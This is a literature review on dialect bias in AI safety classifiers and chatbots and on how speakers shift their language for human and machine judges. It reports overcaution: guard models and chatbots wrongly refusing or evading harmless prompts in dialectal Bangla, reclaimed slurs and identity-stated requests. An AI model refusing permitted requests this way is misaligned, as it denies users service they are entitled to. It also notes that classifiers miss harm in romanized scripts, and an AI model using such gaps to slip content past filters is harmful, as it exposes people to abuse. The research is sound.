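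Still, other evidence points the same way. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All five flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too much counter-speech (replies that challenge hate), though OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. The only model dates the paper lists are from 2023, so its results aren't evidence about the current services. Sabadin and colleagues found that a newer guard model, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard from 2025, flagged 52% of the harmless reclaimed slurs in the HateCheck test set.

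The five commercial services also relied heavily on words that name a group, such as "black", so a person writing in Standard English can trigger a flag by mentioning their own race. To avoid such a flag, they would have to drop the word or change the subject, because standardizing their grammar would not help. None of these results show how the same systems treat AAE grammar on its own.

### Refusals in dialectal Bangla

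The highest rates of wrongful refusal for a dialect come from a study of Bangla. In *BanglaVeilGuard*, Hassan and Hossain (2026) built a small classifier that screens Bangla prompts before they reach a chatbot. They tested it on standard Bangla, regional dialect and four other written forms, such as misspelled text and Bangla in Latin letters.

With the guard in place, users of three chatbots (Claude Opus 4.8, BanglaLLama and TituLLM) would have had 73.3% of their harmless dialect prompts refused, compared with 33% to 40% of their harmless prompts in standard Bangla. With a fourth chatbot, TigerLLM-1B, the rates were 60.7% for dialect and 33.3% for standard Bangla.

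The guard's design suggests how this can happen. For each prompt, it estimates the probability of three labels: unsafe, safe, and "safe-sensitive", which covers delicate but harmless subjects such as a friend's effect on one's mental health. It refuses the prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. It also refuses if no label has a probability above 0.55, which it treats as a sign that the classifier is too uncertain. Suppose a prompt gets 0.50 for safe, 0.40 for safe-sensitive and 0.10 for unsafe. The guard refuses it, even though it estimates a 90% chance that the prompt is harmless. Anything that makes a classifier less certain, such as a dialect rare in its training data, can therefore cause a refusal even when the text doesn't look harmful. Hassan and Hossain suspect that this happened, but they don't report how many of the refusals came from the uncertainty rule.

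There are good reasons not to lean on the exact numbers:

- The samples are tiny. A rate of 73.3% is what 11 refusals out of 15 prompts would give, and the standard Bangla rates correspond to 5 or 6 out of 15. The TigerLLM-1B figures fit 17 out of 28 and 10 out of 30.
- The three chatbots with identical results don't confirm each other. The guard makes its decision before the chatbot is involved, so this is probably one set of decisions counted three times.
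- The dialect prompts aren't translations of the standard ones. They come from a collection of regional hate speech, so even the harmless ones may be closer to the line.

Without the guard, Claude Opus 4.8 refused none of the harmless dialect prompts, according to a scoring program that looked for stock refusal phrases in answers cut off at 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The same program counted Claude as going along with 93.8% of the *unsafe* prompts, so it may well have missed refusals of both kinds of prompt. One chatbot, TigerLLM-9B, did seem to penalize dialect without a guard. It refused 60.0% of the harmless dialect prompts and 13.3% of the standard ones, again in samples of about 15.

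### Dialect and stated identity

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) concluded nearly the opposite, that chatbots refuse less when the user writes in dialect. They took 2,219 prompts derived from Wikipedia, on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked two open models for a one-sentence response to each, using six versions of the instruction. In three, the user said he was a sales executive and a White, Black or Singaporean man. The other three gave no biography and were written in AAE, Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or Standard English. This produced over 24,000 responses.

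Qwen3-VL-8B never refused, so the study's findings about refusals all come from Gemma 3 12B. According to the paper, dialect reduced the probability of a refusal to near zero, but that is a regression's prediction, and the raw counts are less striking. The table gives the number of evasive replies, such as requests for the full prompt, out of roughly 2,200 replies for each instruction.

| Instruction | Evasive replies | Share |
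|---|---|---|
| Standard English, user says he is Black | 630 | 29% |
| AAE, no biography | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 | 1% |

The AAE instruction did no better than the Standard English one. It did far better than the instruction in which the user said he was Black, but those two instructions differ both in dialect and in whether they include a biography. Only the Singlish instruction clearly did better than the Standard English one.

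Even the Singlish result may not be about dialect. Each dialect cue was a single synthetic line, and the Wikipedia material after it stayed in Standard English. Both dialect lines also asked for help, while the Standard English control only gave the instruction. That small difference in wording could matter in a task as odd as responding to an unfinished sentence. Haq and Saldías checked the lines against linguistic descriptions of the two varieties, but native speakers didn't write them, and Haq and Saldías acknowledge that the lines aren't fully natural dialect.

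It's also doubtful that a safety mechanism caused most of these failures. Only 38 of the 1,743 unanswered prompts got an explicit refusal on policy grounds. The other 98% got evasive replies, which Haq and Saldías call "soft refusals". They found that 706 prompts got an answer under some instructions and an evasion under others, and they take this as a sign that guardrails react to identity. But a chatbot that receives a biography, a request for help and half a sentence might reasonably ask what the user wants.

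The comparison *between* the biographies is much cleaner, because they differ in a single word. Writing "Black" instead of "White" raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points, and writing "Singaporean" lowered it by 1.8 points. So Gemma did respond differently to stated race, whatever the mechanism. Haq and Saldías note that many chatbots store facts about their users, so a person who mentioned their race once could get worse service in later conversations without knowing why. Switching to Standard English wouldn't help, since the sentence stating their race was already in Standard English.

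Stated identity also affected how blunt the answers were. When asked about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models used vague phrases such as "legal trouble" with users who said they were Black or Singaporean, but told users who wrote in dialect that he had been convicted and had served time in prison. On average the difference was slight. When dialect replaced the biography, answers became more negative relative to those for White users, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Black users and about 0.02 for Singaporean users.

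### Missed harm

Unfamiliar writing can also make a classifier miss harm. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, gave six language models the same Bangla prompts in different written forms and asked them to rate the danger. The models rated 47.0% of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters. This is a difference in script, not dialect, but many Bangla speakers type in Latin letters.

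Even a single change of script affects guard models differently. PolyGuard missed 32.7% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60.4% of the same prompts in Latin letters. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on the Latin-letter versions, missing 51.8% of them and 57.3% of the originals.

The six language models flagged only 0.8% of the safe prompts in Bangla script, whereas BanglaVeilGuard flagged too many. But most of the safe prompts given to the six models were product reviews that the researchers had turned into customer-service requests, which hardly any filter should struggle with. The two studies do show how much depends on the designers' choices. Hassan and Hossain tuned their guard to catch as many unsafe prompts as it could without too many false alarms. It caught 88.5% of the unsafe prompts but also refused many safe ones.

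Sabadin and colleagues measured both kinds of error for five open systems in eleven languages. One test set contains harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes a slur to condemn it. The other contains hateful sentences that insult a group without slurs or swearing. Both sets are hard by design, so the error rates are much higher than they would be for everyday messages. The table shows results for the three guard models in three of the languages.

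| Guard model | Error | English | Arabic | Romanized Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Harmless text flagged | 41.3% | 43.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Hate missed | 15.0% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless text flagged | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Hate missed | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | Harmless text flagged | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| PolyGuard | Hate missed | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

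The guard models barely distinguish hate from harmless text in romanized Hindi (Hindi typed in Latin letters). They flag less of both, so romanized Hindi has the lowest false-positive rate even though the models work poorly on it. In Arabic, PolyGuard flags more harmless text than in any other language and misses more hate than in any language except Hindi.

In English, the larger Qwen3Guard model is clearly better than the small one, making fewer errors of both kinds. In Arabic and romanized Hindi, it is barely better at telling the two sets apart. A company that upgrades its guard model could therefore improve its average results while the worst-served users gain almost nothing. These results compare languages, so applying them to dialects of English would be a guess.

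Two of the paper's three authors founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behavior online, and the third is an adviser to it. The paper argues for judging messages by what they do rather than by their vocabulary, and the company builds something close to that. This is a reason for some caution about the argument, but less so about the measurements, because the test sentences and models are public and the researchers have released their code.

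### Changes in accuracy with no clear direction

Two larger studies cover many more dialects but can't show who gets flagged. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2025) tested how five language models judge the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. The paper's first version, from 2024, reports results for three fairly small models. Moving from the standard variety to a dialect changed a model's accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average. For the ten English dialects, the average change was between 2 and 4 points, and all three models were most accurate on Standard English.

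A much bigger problem was that the models matched the human toxicity ratings only about 49% of the time, even on a scale reduced to a few broad levels. The 4-point figure also counts gains and losses in accuracy the same way. It could even hide a serious flagging gap, because a model that flagged more harmless statements in a dialect but also caught more toxic ones could end up with the same accuracy. This pattern is realistic, since NSFW-T, the image-prompt filter, flagged more of everything in AAE.

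Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *DIA-HARM*, tested 16 disinformation detectors on 50 English dialects. When the original text was written by a human, the detectors' F1 score, a single measure of missed cases and false alarms, fell by 1.4–3.6% in dialect. Scores on AI-generated text hardly changed. Some detectors' scores fell by more than 33% on a mix of human-written and AI-generated text.

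A drop in F1 could mean that detectors label more false claims in dialect as true or that they label more true ones as false, and only the second would hurt an honest speaker. The dialect text also came from a program that applied grammatical rules to Standard English and, in one case, turned "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are". Some of the drop may come from sentences that no speaker of any dialect would write.

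### Which errors a user could feel as a penalty

The table lists the main results that compare language varieties or concern reclaimed words. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

| System | Variety | Direction of error | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Reclaimed slurs in English | Flags harmless text | 100% of reclaimed uses | Chance and Chang |
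| BanglaVeilGuard | Dialectal Bangla | Refuses harmless prompts | 61–73%, against 33–40% in standard Bangla | Hassan and Hossain |
| Gemma 3 12B | AAE cue | Almost no difference | 5% evasive replies, against 4% in Standard English | Haq and Saldías |
| Gemma 3 12B | Singlish cue | Fewer evasive replies | 1%, against 4% in Standard English | Haq and Saldías |
| Six language models | Romanized Bangla | Miss unsafe prompts | 63%, against 47% in Bangla script | Kabir and colleagues |
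| Qwen3Guard 8B | Romanized Hindi | Misses hate | 77%, against 9% in English | Sabadin and colleagues |
| Three language models | Ten English dialects | Unknown | Accuracy changes by 2–4 points | Faisal and colleagues |
| 16 disinformation detectors | 50 English dialects | Unknown | F1 falls by 1.4–3.6% on human-written text | Lucas and colleagues |

A wrongful refusal is the error that users are most likely to experience as a penalty. Someone who asks a harmless question in dialectal Bangla and gets a stock refusal knows at once that something has gone wrong. If the same question gets an answer in standard Bangla, they have an obvious reason to switch. BanglaVeilGuard is the clearest example here of a system that could have this effect, but it's a research prototype tested on very few prompts.

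A flag on a reclaimed slur can be just as noticeable if a platform deletes the post, but the author will probably blame the word and respell it or leave it out.

Users would probably take Gemma's evasive replies for misunderstandings. When Gemma asks for the full prompt, they have no particular reason to suspect a filter or to link the problem to having mentioned their race.

When a classifier misses harm in dialect, it doesn't penalize the writer and, if anything, gives people with bad intentions a reason to avoid the standard variety. This harms whoever receives the abuse, as well as dialect speakers who would have been better off with a warning than an answer. Those people might come to distrust a platform, but they would have no reason to standardize their own writing, because doing so wouldn't protect them from other people's messages.

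## How speakers change their language when an institution judges them

When a chatbot refuses a harmless question, the user has a reason to change something, but not necessarily their dialect. Linguists have studied for about sixty years when people shift away from a stigmatized dialect, nearly always with a human listener such as an interviewer, a customer or a teacher. They have measured large shifts, but it is much less clear that judgment causes them, because the people who judge others at school or at work also tend to be strangers who speak Standard English.

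### Attention, audience, approval and price

The American linguist William Labov interviewed people on New York's Lower East Side in the 1960s and concluded that the more attention people pay to their speech, the more standard it becomes. *Dialects and Style* (Wolfram and Schilling, 2015) describes how people in his interviews chatted, read a passage aloud, read out a list of words and finally read pairs such as *sauce* and *source*, which some New Yorkers pronounced alike. Each task drew more attention to pronunciation than the last, and stigmatized pronunciations such as "fahm" for *farm* became rarer. Lower-middle-class speakers shifted the most, pronouncing more *r*'s than upper-middle-class speakers in the most formal tasks, which Labov attributed to their concern with moving up socially.

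People who attend to how they speak don't always shift toward the standard. When residents of Ocracoke, an island in North Carolina, perform their accent for tourists ("hoi toid" for *high tide*), they attend closely to their speech and sound less standard than usual.

In *Language style as audience design* (1984), Bell argued that speakers change their style in response to their audience, and that attention to their speech is at most a mechanism for that change. His own evidence came from New Zealand newscasters, some of whom read the news for two stations from the same studios. They sounded more British on the national station than on the local one, often when reading the same script, and it's hard to see why they would have paid more attention to their speech on one station than on the other.

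Bell also reexamined the main experiment behind the attention theory. The psychologist George Mahl had played noise through a man's earphones so that he couldn't hear himself, and in some conditions had also turned him away from the interviewer. The noise lowered the man's standard pronunciations of the *th* in words like *them*, which he sometimes said as *dem*, by 13 percentage points. But turning away mattered more for the *th* in words like *through*, lowering standard pronunciations by 24 points without the noise and by 9 points with it. Bell took this to mean that awareness of the listener outweighs attention to one's own voice. The evidence for that is thin, because all the data come from one man and the two effects were close when averaged over both sounds. Turning away lowered standard pronunciations by about 10 points and the noise by about 8.

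According to Howard Giles's communication accommodation theory, as quoted by Wolfram and Schilling, people converge on a listener's way of speaking when they want the listener's approval and expect converging to be worthwhile, or when they want to communicate efficiently, unless social norms call for something else. The theory therefore covers both motives that a chatbot user might have after a refusal, avoiding a penalty and being understood. People diverge when they see an encounter as one between groups and want to emphasize their own group, or when they want to keep the listener at a distance.

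The theory also claims, in Kou and colleagues' summary, that speakers converge upward, toward the higher-status variety. A counterexample comes from a Cardiff travel agency, where Nikolas Coupland recorded an assistant with clients from every occupational class. Bell used Coupland's figures to work out how far she moved toward each group. She went about 55% of the way to the pronunciation of clients from lower classes than her own. With clients from higher classes, her shifts were small, and half the time they were away from the clients' pronunciation. She was a salesperson and wanted her clients' business. Perhaps people converge toward whoever has something they need, and often converge upward because employers, teachers and officials have more to give.

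The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described every setting as a market in which some ways of speaking are worth more than others, and schools and employers do much to set their value. People learn how their own speech is valued and censor themselves in advance, mostly without calculating. Those who respect the standard but haven't mastered it may overcorrect, like Labov's lower-middle-class speakers, or say as little as possible. If Bourdieu is right, people can change how they speak even when no particular judge is present. They can also fall silent, which would leave no standardized text to study.

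### The same speaker with different listeners

The best-known test of Bell's theory involved a teenager from East Palo Alto, California, whom John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox called Foxy Boston. In 1990 she talked with McNair-Knox, a Black woman she knew, while three other Black teenagers occasionally joined in. In 1991 she talked alone with a white graduate student she didn't know. *African American Vernacular English in California* (Rickford, 2015) reports that she left the standard *-s* off verbs ("she walk") 73% of the time with McNair-Knox and 36% of the time with the student. Her use of habitual *be* fell from 241 times an hour to 78. Two of the five features the researchers counted didn't differ significantly between the two interviews.

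Alim (2005), in *'You Know My Steez'*, pointed out that these interviews don't show whether Foxy was responding to the interviewers' race or to how well she knew them. To separate the two, he had four Black teenagers each talk with the same eight strangers, four Black and four white. Half the strangers were men, and half were familiar with hip-hop culture. Alim counted how often the teenagers left out *is* or *are*, then recorded the same four talking with their Black friends. The table compares his figures with Foxy's and with some from a 1969 study of Black speakers in Detroit.

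| Speakers | Situation | *Is* or *are* left out |
|---|---|---|
| Foxy Boston | Black interviewer she knew | 70% |
| Foxy Boston | White interviewer she didn't know | 40% |
| Alim's four teenagers | Black friends | 80% |
| Alim's four teenagers | Black strangers | 37% |
| Alim's four teenagers | White strangers | 11% |
| Black speakers in Detroit | Interview | 42% |
| Black speakers in Detroit | Reading aloud | 8% |

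When the listeners were strangers, their race made a difference of 26 percentage points. When the listeners were Black, familiarity made a difference of 43 points, although the recording with friends was much shorter and was a group conversation. Race alone wasn't decisive either. Taken together, the four teenagers left out verbs slightly more often with the white man who knew hip-hop than with the Black woman who didn't.

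These shifts are very large, even though nobody was grading, hiring or punishing anyone. The teenagers may have felt judged by the strangers, but they may just as well have been changing how they spoke as most people do with strangers. A researcher who saw only the 11% and the 80% could easily attribute the effect to an institution when it mostly comes from not knowing the other person.

The findings also depend on the feature and perhaps on age. John Baugh's study of adults in Los Angeles in the 1970s found no reliable change between situations in how often speakers left out *is* or *are*, but it did find a change for the possessive *-s* ("Janet book"). Alim suspects that adults and adolescents differ in this. Foxy left out *is* and *are* 90% of the time at 13 and 35% at 34, so an adult may have less to shift.

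### The judge's status and the judge's own speech

Priming, the tendency to repeat what one has recently heard, could explain much of this more simply. As Kou and colleagues note, priming predicts that speakers will converge toward any variety they hear, whatever its status. If priming were the only cause, a judge would affect people's language only through how he or she talked, and a classifier, which doesn't talk, would have no effect.

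Speakers also adjust to how they expect a listener to talk, even when the listener talks differently. Wolfram and Schilling describe a 1972 study by Ralph Fasold in Washington, DC, in which Black speakers used more AAE features with Black interviewers than with white ones, even though most of the Black interviewers spoke Standard English or something close to it. Bell cites a better controlled experiment with two native speakers of standard Thai as interviewers, who matched in every social respect except that one was ethnically Chinese. People used more Chinese-influenced vowels with the Chinese interviewer, and so moved away from how the interviewer actually spoke. Users might likewise adjust to a filter that they wrongly believe penalizes AAE.

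Foxy's case is less clear. Rickford concludes that she was responding to who her interviewers were, not to how they spoke. Wolfram and Schilling read the same study as showing that she could adjust to how much AAE her interviewers generally used. Rickford ran the study, which gives that conclusion some weight, but a handful of interviews with one teenager can't really settle which reading is right.

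None of these studies isolates the effect of being judged. The Thai experiment separates the listener's identity from the listener's speech, but neither interviewer had any power over the people interviewed. In the closest experiment in Bell's review, from 1975, people spoke more formally when they thought their listener was socially superior, but social status isn't quite the same as the power to mark someone down.

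Job interviewers have power over applicants, but interviews make it hard to separate the effect of being judged from the tendency to match the listener. *Indexing traditional and modern professional values*, a study of Flemish job interviews, describes applicants adjusting their style to match the interviewer's, and cites a 1997 paper by Willemyns, Gallois, Callan and Pittam on how an interviewer's accent and gender affect the applicant's accent. Matching the interviewer differs from moving toward the standard only when the interviewer has a strong accent, and then an applicant who wants the job may have a reason to sound less standard. To find out what judgment adds, a researcher would need to keep the listener the same and tell only some speakers that their performance counts.

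Another interview with Foxy comes closer to showing an institution's influence. Talking with her usual Black interviewers, she used surprisingly little habitual *be* and dropped *is* and *are* less often. At the time she was attending a mostly white high school and had recently been to several motivational programs that presented Standard English as a way of getting ahead. Bell calls it referee design when speakers orient toward a group that isn't present. The conversation was also less relaxed than the others, so school may not explain the change. If it does, the school's standard affected her speech even when nobody was enforcing it.

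### What the standard gets people

Speakers who expect a penalty for their dialect are often right. For *Dialect on Trial*, a Black professor recorded the same two-minute account of his weekend in AAE and in Standard English, made to sound like an alibi. Each of 116 students heard one version. Those who heard the AAE version thought the speaker was more likely to belong to a gang. Switching to Standard English was only a limited help, however, since most of the students guessed that he had no college degree.

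*Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) combined 139 results and found that people see candidates with standard accents as more hireable. Employers may worry that a nonstandard accent will get in the way of the job, or they may be prejudiced against people who sound like outsiders. These explanations mirror the speaker's own two motives, and an applicant gains from sounding standard whichever explanation is right.

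McCluney, Durkee and colleagues studied racial code-switching in *To be, or not to be…Black* (2021). They define it as Black people mirroring the norms, behaviors and attributes of white people to get better outcomes. PsyPost reported in *Black employees are perceived as more professional when they adjust their behavior* (2021) that observers see Black employees who do this as more professional. The definition covers much more than language, so this is only partly evidence about dialect.

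All three studies measured listeners. They show that the standard variety pays, but not how many people change their speech because of it. Stewart, in *Why Are You Talking White?*, cites a 2019 survey in which 48% of Black adults with a college degree felt a need to code-switch, compared with 37% of those without one. Graduates may spend more time in mostly white institutions, or college may have made them more aware of what they were already doing. Either way, more than half of the graduates reported no such need. (People can also shift without noticing, which a survey will miss.)

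### Speech and writing

Nearly all of this research concerns speech, but chatbot users mostly type. *Is Sociolinguistics Lacking in Style?* (1999) criticized researchers for seeming reluctant to consider how written language shapes people's ideas of prestige and the standard. The criticism was reasonable. If people learn to treat written language as correct, the act of writing may cause much of the change in language that linguists have attributed to listeners.

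The Detroit figures are weak evidence of what the same people would have written themselves. Speakers left out *is* and *are* 42% of the time in interviews and 8% of the time when reading aloud, but when reading they had the verbs printed on the page. Alim also warns that someone reading aloud is interacting with a text and not with a person.

Studies in schools offer better evidence. *African American English–Speaking Students* measured dialect shifting in 165 Black pupils in grades one to five by comparing how often features of African American English appeared in the stories they told and the stories they wrote. *A Comparison of Oral and Written English Styles in African American Students* also compared speech and writing, in 15 third graders and 15 eighth graders. The researchers expected the third graders to write much as they spoke and the eighth graders to keep speech and writing distinct.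 If that expectation is right, writing in Standard English is a habit that takes years of schooling to form, and adults who have it will write that way to a chatbot without thinking about filters.

School writing is imperfect evidence, though, because teachers usually read and correct it. A pupil may drop habitual *be* from an essay because the essay is written or because a teacher will read it. The reader seems to matter a great deal, since people write huge amounts of AAE on Twitter for followers who write the same way. One AAE speaker whom Cunningham and colleagues interviewed keeps auto-correct off for text messages but loves it for emails and Microsoft Word. That person evidently has two norms for writing and switches between them depending on the reader.

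It's unclear whether people follow the norms of texting or of more formal writing when they use a chatbot. The chat window looks like a texting app, but the chatbot is unfamiliar and replies in polished Standard English.

### When people keep their dialect

A dialect matters to the people who speak it. In *The meaning of style*, Eckert recounts Labov's finding that on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, the local vowel in words like *right* had become a symbol in a struggle over the island's future. Islanders who switched to the mainland vowel would have been taking a side. Hip-hop artists go further and move away from the standard in their lyrics, where they leave out *is* and *are* more often than in conversation, according to research that Alim cites. They do this while performing for a huge audience and paying close attention to every word.

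Linguists call this covert prestige, the value that a stigmatized variety has among its own speakers even if they would call it incorrect when asked. Studies of attitudes usually find that listeners rate standard speakers higher on status and nonstandard speakers higher on solidarity, meaning warmth and closeness. But a low-status dialect apparently doesn't always get higher solidarity ratings. In *English language attitudes in Australia*, 138 Australians rated speakers with 12 accents, and the Broad Australian accent had no such advantage.

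Communities can also accept varieties that fall between dialect and standard. In the 1970s, Mary Hoover surveyed 80 Black parents in East Palo Alto and Oakland. Rickford reports that 85% of them accepted, in every setting, a variety with standard grammar and Black pronunciation. They also accepted AAE grammar in many settings, depending on the topic and the listener. Combining standard grammar with Black pronunciation lets speakers meet an institution's demands and still sound like themselves, but in typed text this variety mostly looks like ordinary Standard English. Standardizing could therefore be easier in a chat window, because nobody has to put on a "white" voice, but also more complete, because pronunciation can't convey identity there.

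Speakers who switch also risk sounding fake. Giles found that listeners may see someone who converges too much as patronizing or ingratiating, and the title of Stewart's chapter, *Why Are You Talking White?*, is a question that Black people hear from other Black people. This risk depends on an audience of peers, so it should be lower in a private chat than in a classroom. People who would never switch in front of their friends might do so with a chatbot.

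Some speakers can't switch completely. *Variable Production of African American English Across Oracy and Literacy Contexts* (Thompson, Craig and Washington, 2004) starts from the premise that some AAE-speaking children can shift to Standard English for schoolwork and others can't, and that those who can will probably do better. Even fluent switchers don't adjust every feature of their speech. Bell estimates that one or two in every ten of the features linguists study hardly change with the situation, because listeners don't judge them and speakers have no reason to notice them. In Foxy's interviews, noticeable features such as habitual *be* seemed easier to adjust than rarer ones such as the missing possessive *-s*, although Baugh's adults did adjust the possessive. A user who tries to write standard English to satisfy a filter may therefore remove the best-known features of AAE but leave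 others, and the effort is wasted if the filter reacts to those.

Finally, some speakers who appear to converge with a listener may be using standard language to keep their distance. The teenager in Alim's study who shifted her speech most between Black and white strangers, whom he calls Amira, was also the most outspoken about race at her school and was known for trying to stop classmates from using the n-word. It seems unlikely that she was the most eager of the four to win white strangers' approval, and she may have used Standard English to distance herself from them. Alim says her case needs more work, but it is a reason not to assume that every shift toward standard language reflects fear or deference.

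### How much effort it takes

Most people, whatever their race, change their style between settings. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Code Switching?* distinguishes this from self-protective code-switching, which people do to avoid discrimination and which may not be equally common in every group. Two people can therefore change their style equally between home and work when only one of them does it to avoid discrimination.

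Most of the evidence that switching is tiring is self-report. The speakers Cunningham and colleagues interviewed described it as an effort, though they were talking about voice technology. Reading research is relevant because children who speak one dialect at home and read another may have extra work to do. *Impact of dialect use on a basic component of learning to read* describes little agreement on whether the difference matters, and notes that the linguist John McWhorter asserted, without giving evidence, that it doesn't. *African American English speaking 2nd graders, verbal–s, and educational achievement* counts many studies in which children who use more AAE do worse on measures of language and literacy, and fewer in which they do better, but neither pattern measures effort. Good readers may also pick up Standard English because they see more of it, in which case reading causes the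 shift rather than the reverse.

Ellen Douglas-Cowie recorded ten villagers in Northern Ireland with a neighbor and then for two hours with an English stranger. They spoke in a more standard way with the stranger, but all of them drifted back toward the local dialect in the second hour. Bell attributes this to growing familiarity, but fatigue would produce the same pattern. Either way, people sound more standard in the first few minutes of an encounter than they will later. A study that looks only at people's first messages to a chatbot could therefore overestimate how standard their later messages will be.

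### A judge that nobody can see

Bell sorts listeners by whether the speaker knows they are there, accepts them as part of the conversation, and addresses them directly. The last column of the table applies his categories to a chat with an AI model.

| Role | Speaker knows | Speaker accepts | Speaker addresses | In a moderated chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Yes | Yes | Yes | The chatbot |
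| Auditor | Yes | Yes | No | A friend reading along |
| Overhearer | Yes | No | No | A classifier that the user knows about |
| Eavesdropper | No | No | No | A classifier that the user doesn't know about |

Bell hypothesized that each audience role affects speech less than the one ranked above it, and that eavesdroppers can't affect speech at all. If so, even a filter that users know about would influence their language less than the chatbot's own Standard English would.

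Bell's audience design hypothesis may underrate power, because it ranks listeners by their distance from the conversation rather than by what they can do to the speaker. A cashier whose manager is within earshot probably adjusts their speech to the manager as much as to the customer. Unlike most overhearers, a safety classifier can block a message, so users may adapt to it more than Bell's ranking would predict.

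Job applications are the closest human parallel, because they are written and the judge is out of sight. *McCluney Talks Racial Code Switching*, an article in the Boston College student newspaper The Heights, reports a talk in which Courtney McCluney described Black and Asian applicants who changed their names and résumés to seem "more white". Applicants who did this were twice as likely to get a call back. So people will standardize for a judge they have never met. But these applicants changed their names and résumés, not their grammar, and they had a fairly good idea of what employers wanted.

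Chatbot users have a much vaguer idea of what a filter will accept. They may rely on a stereotype, as salespeople do with customers. In Labov's 1962 survey of three New York department stores, how often staff pronounced their *r*'s depended twice as much on which store they worked in as on their age or race. The encounters lasted seconds, too short for staff to adjust to each customer, and Bell concludes that they were speaking to an imagined typical customer. Users imagining a typical filter will probably draw on what school and work have taught them about "proper" English. That would be a poor guide to a filter like WildGuard, which flagged reclaimed slurs, but users would have little chance to learn this.

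Chatbot users also have much less at stake than speakers in a courtroom or a job interview. A wrongly refused prompt usually means a few seconds of retyping, so under Giles's theory users have little reason to adjust their language in advance. But typing *is* takes almost no effort either, and no friend is there to laugh. With so little reason to choose one form over the other, users could easily follow habit. The stakes rise when a flag can lead to someone losing an account, or when the chatbot is screening job applicants. In those cases, the evidence from people judged by other people should be a better guide to how users will write.

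## How people adapt when the assessor is a machine

Companies and colleges increasingly use AI to assess applicants, which gives researchers a way to study how people adapt to a machine assessor. Researchers give everyone the same task, tell some people that a human will assess it and others that an AI will, and compare the results. Participants never hear or read anything from the assessor, so any difference must come from what they believe about it and not from imitation.

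### Changing only the judge

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when an AI was assessing them. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a made-up college and were told that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. The researchers deliberately didn't say what the task was. People who expected an AI agreed more with statements like "I would figure things out logically" and less with ones like "I would go by what felt good to me".

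In other studies, participants ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers then added up the ranks of the four analytical traits. A total of 18 means no preference, and a lower total means that participants presented themselves as more analytical. The table gives some of the main comparisons.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Human judge | AI judge | Effect size |
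|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers applying for a job | 278 | Intuitive (1) to analytical (7) | 4.02 | 4.41 | d = 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | Analytical approach (1–7) | 5.59 | 6.00 | d = 0.44 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | Intuitive approach (1–7) | 4.82 | 4.20 | d = -0.43 |
| Imagined job application | 1,166 | Thinking (1) to feeling (7) | 3.00 | 2.54 | d = -0.30 |
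| Ranking traits to join a research pool | 1,789 | Median total for analytical traits | 18 | 16 | r = 0.11 |

Here *d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and an *r* of 0.11 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2. So the effects are small to moderate, and they are smallest in the two studies where people had something real to gain. (The freelancer study is also the weakest design. The researchers couldn't fully randomize who saw which job, and the question itself reminded applicants that they had to convince an AI.)

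Goergen and colleagues trace the effect to a lay belief that AI gives more weight to analysis than to feelings and intuition. In the college study, participants rated the AI's preference for analytical traits at 5.79 out of 7 and the human's at 4.19, a very large difference (*d* = 1.23). Statistically, this belief accounted for 0.30 of the 0.41-point difference in analytical approach. On its own, this is weak evidence that the belief caused the difference, because participants reported both the belief and their approach in the same survey.

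Better evidence comes from two experiments that changed participants' beliefs about the algorithm. In one, some participants had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong before they ranked their traits. Their median total was 20, the same as for people with a human judge, compared with 18 for people who simply expected an algorithm. In the other, the researchers told some participants that algorithms might be able to focus on emotions and intuition too. Those participants presented themselves as less analytical than people with a human judge. Some may just have followed the instruction's heavy-handed hint, but the researchers never mentioned emotions in the first experiment.

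If a similar belief leads AAE speakers to standardize their writing, a company might be able to weaken it by explaining what its classifier looks for. Goergen and colleagues note that people adjust strategically when they think they know what someone is assessing and think they can guess what the assessor likes. To adjust to a safety classifier in this way, speakers would first have to believe that a program is scoring their words and that it prefers Standard English.

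Most chatbot users don't know for certain what is checking their messages. The 1,421 job applicants in one survey were in a similar position. They had played assessment games made by Equalture, a recruitment software company that hadn't told them whether a human or an algorithm would judge them. On average they suspected mostly an algorithm (4.69 on a scale from 1 to 7). Those with stronger suspicions tended to report adjusting their behavior more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in reported adjustment.

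Another of the studies separates the effect of being judged from the effect of who is judging, which research on human listeners has rarely done. Participants described how they approach tasks, and their analytical scores averaged 5.42 in the group told nothing about an assessment, 5.60 in the group expecting a human judge, and 5.85 in the group expecting an AI. Expecting a human judge therefore raised the average by 0.18 points, and expecting an AI raised it by more than twice as much.

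The shift doesn't seem to depend much on what people know about AI. In a sample representative of the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, AI literacy, attitudes to AI and everyday use of it made no difference to its size. Only age did, with a smaller shift in older people. That could be chance, since the researchers tested over a dozen characteristics. The shift also shrank, but didn't disappear, when people heard that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision.

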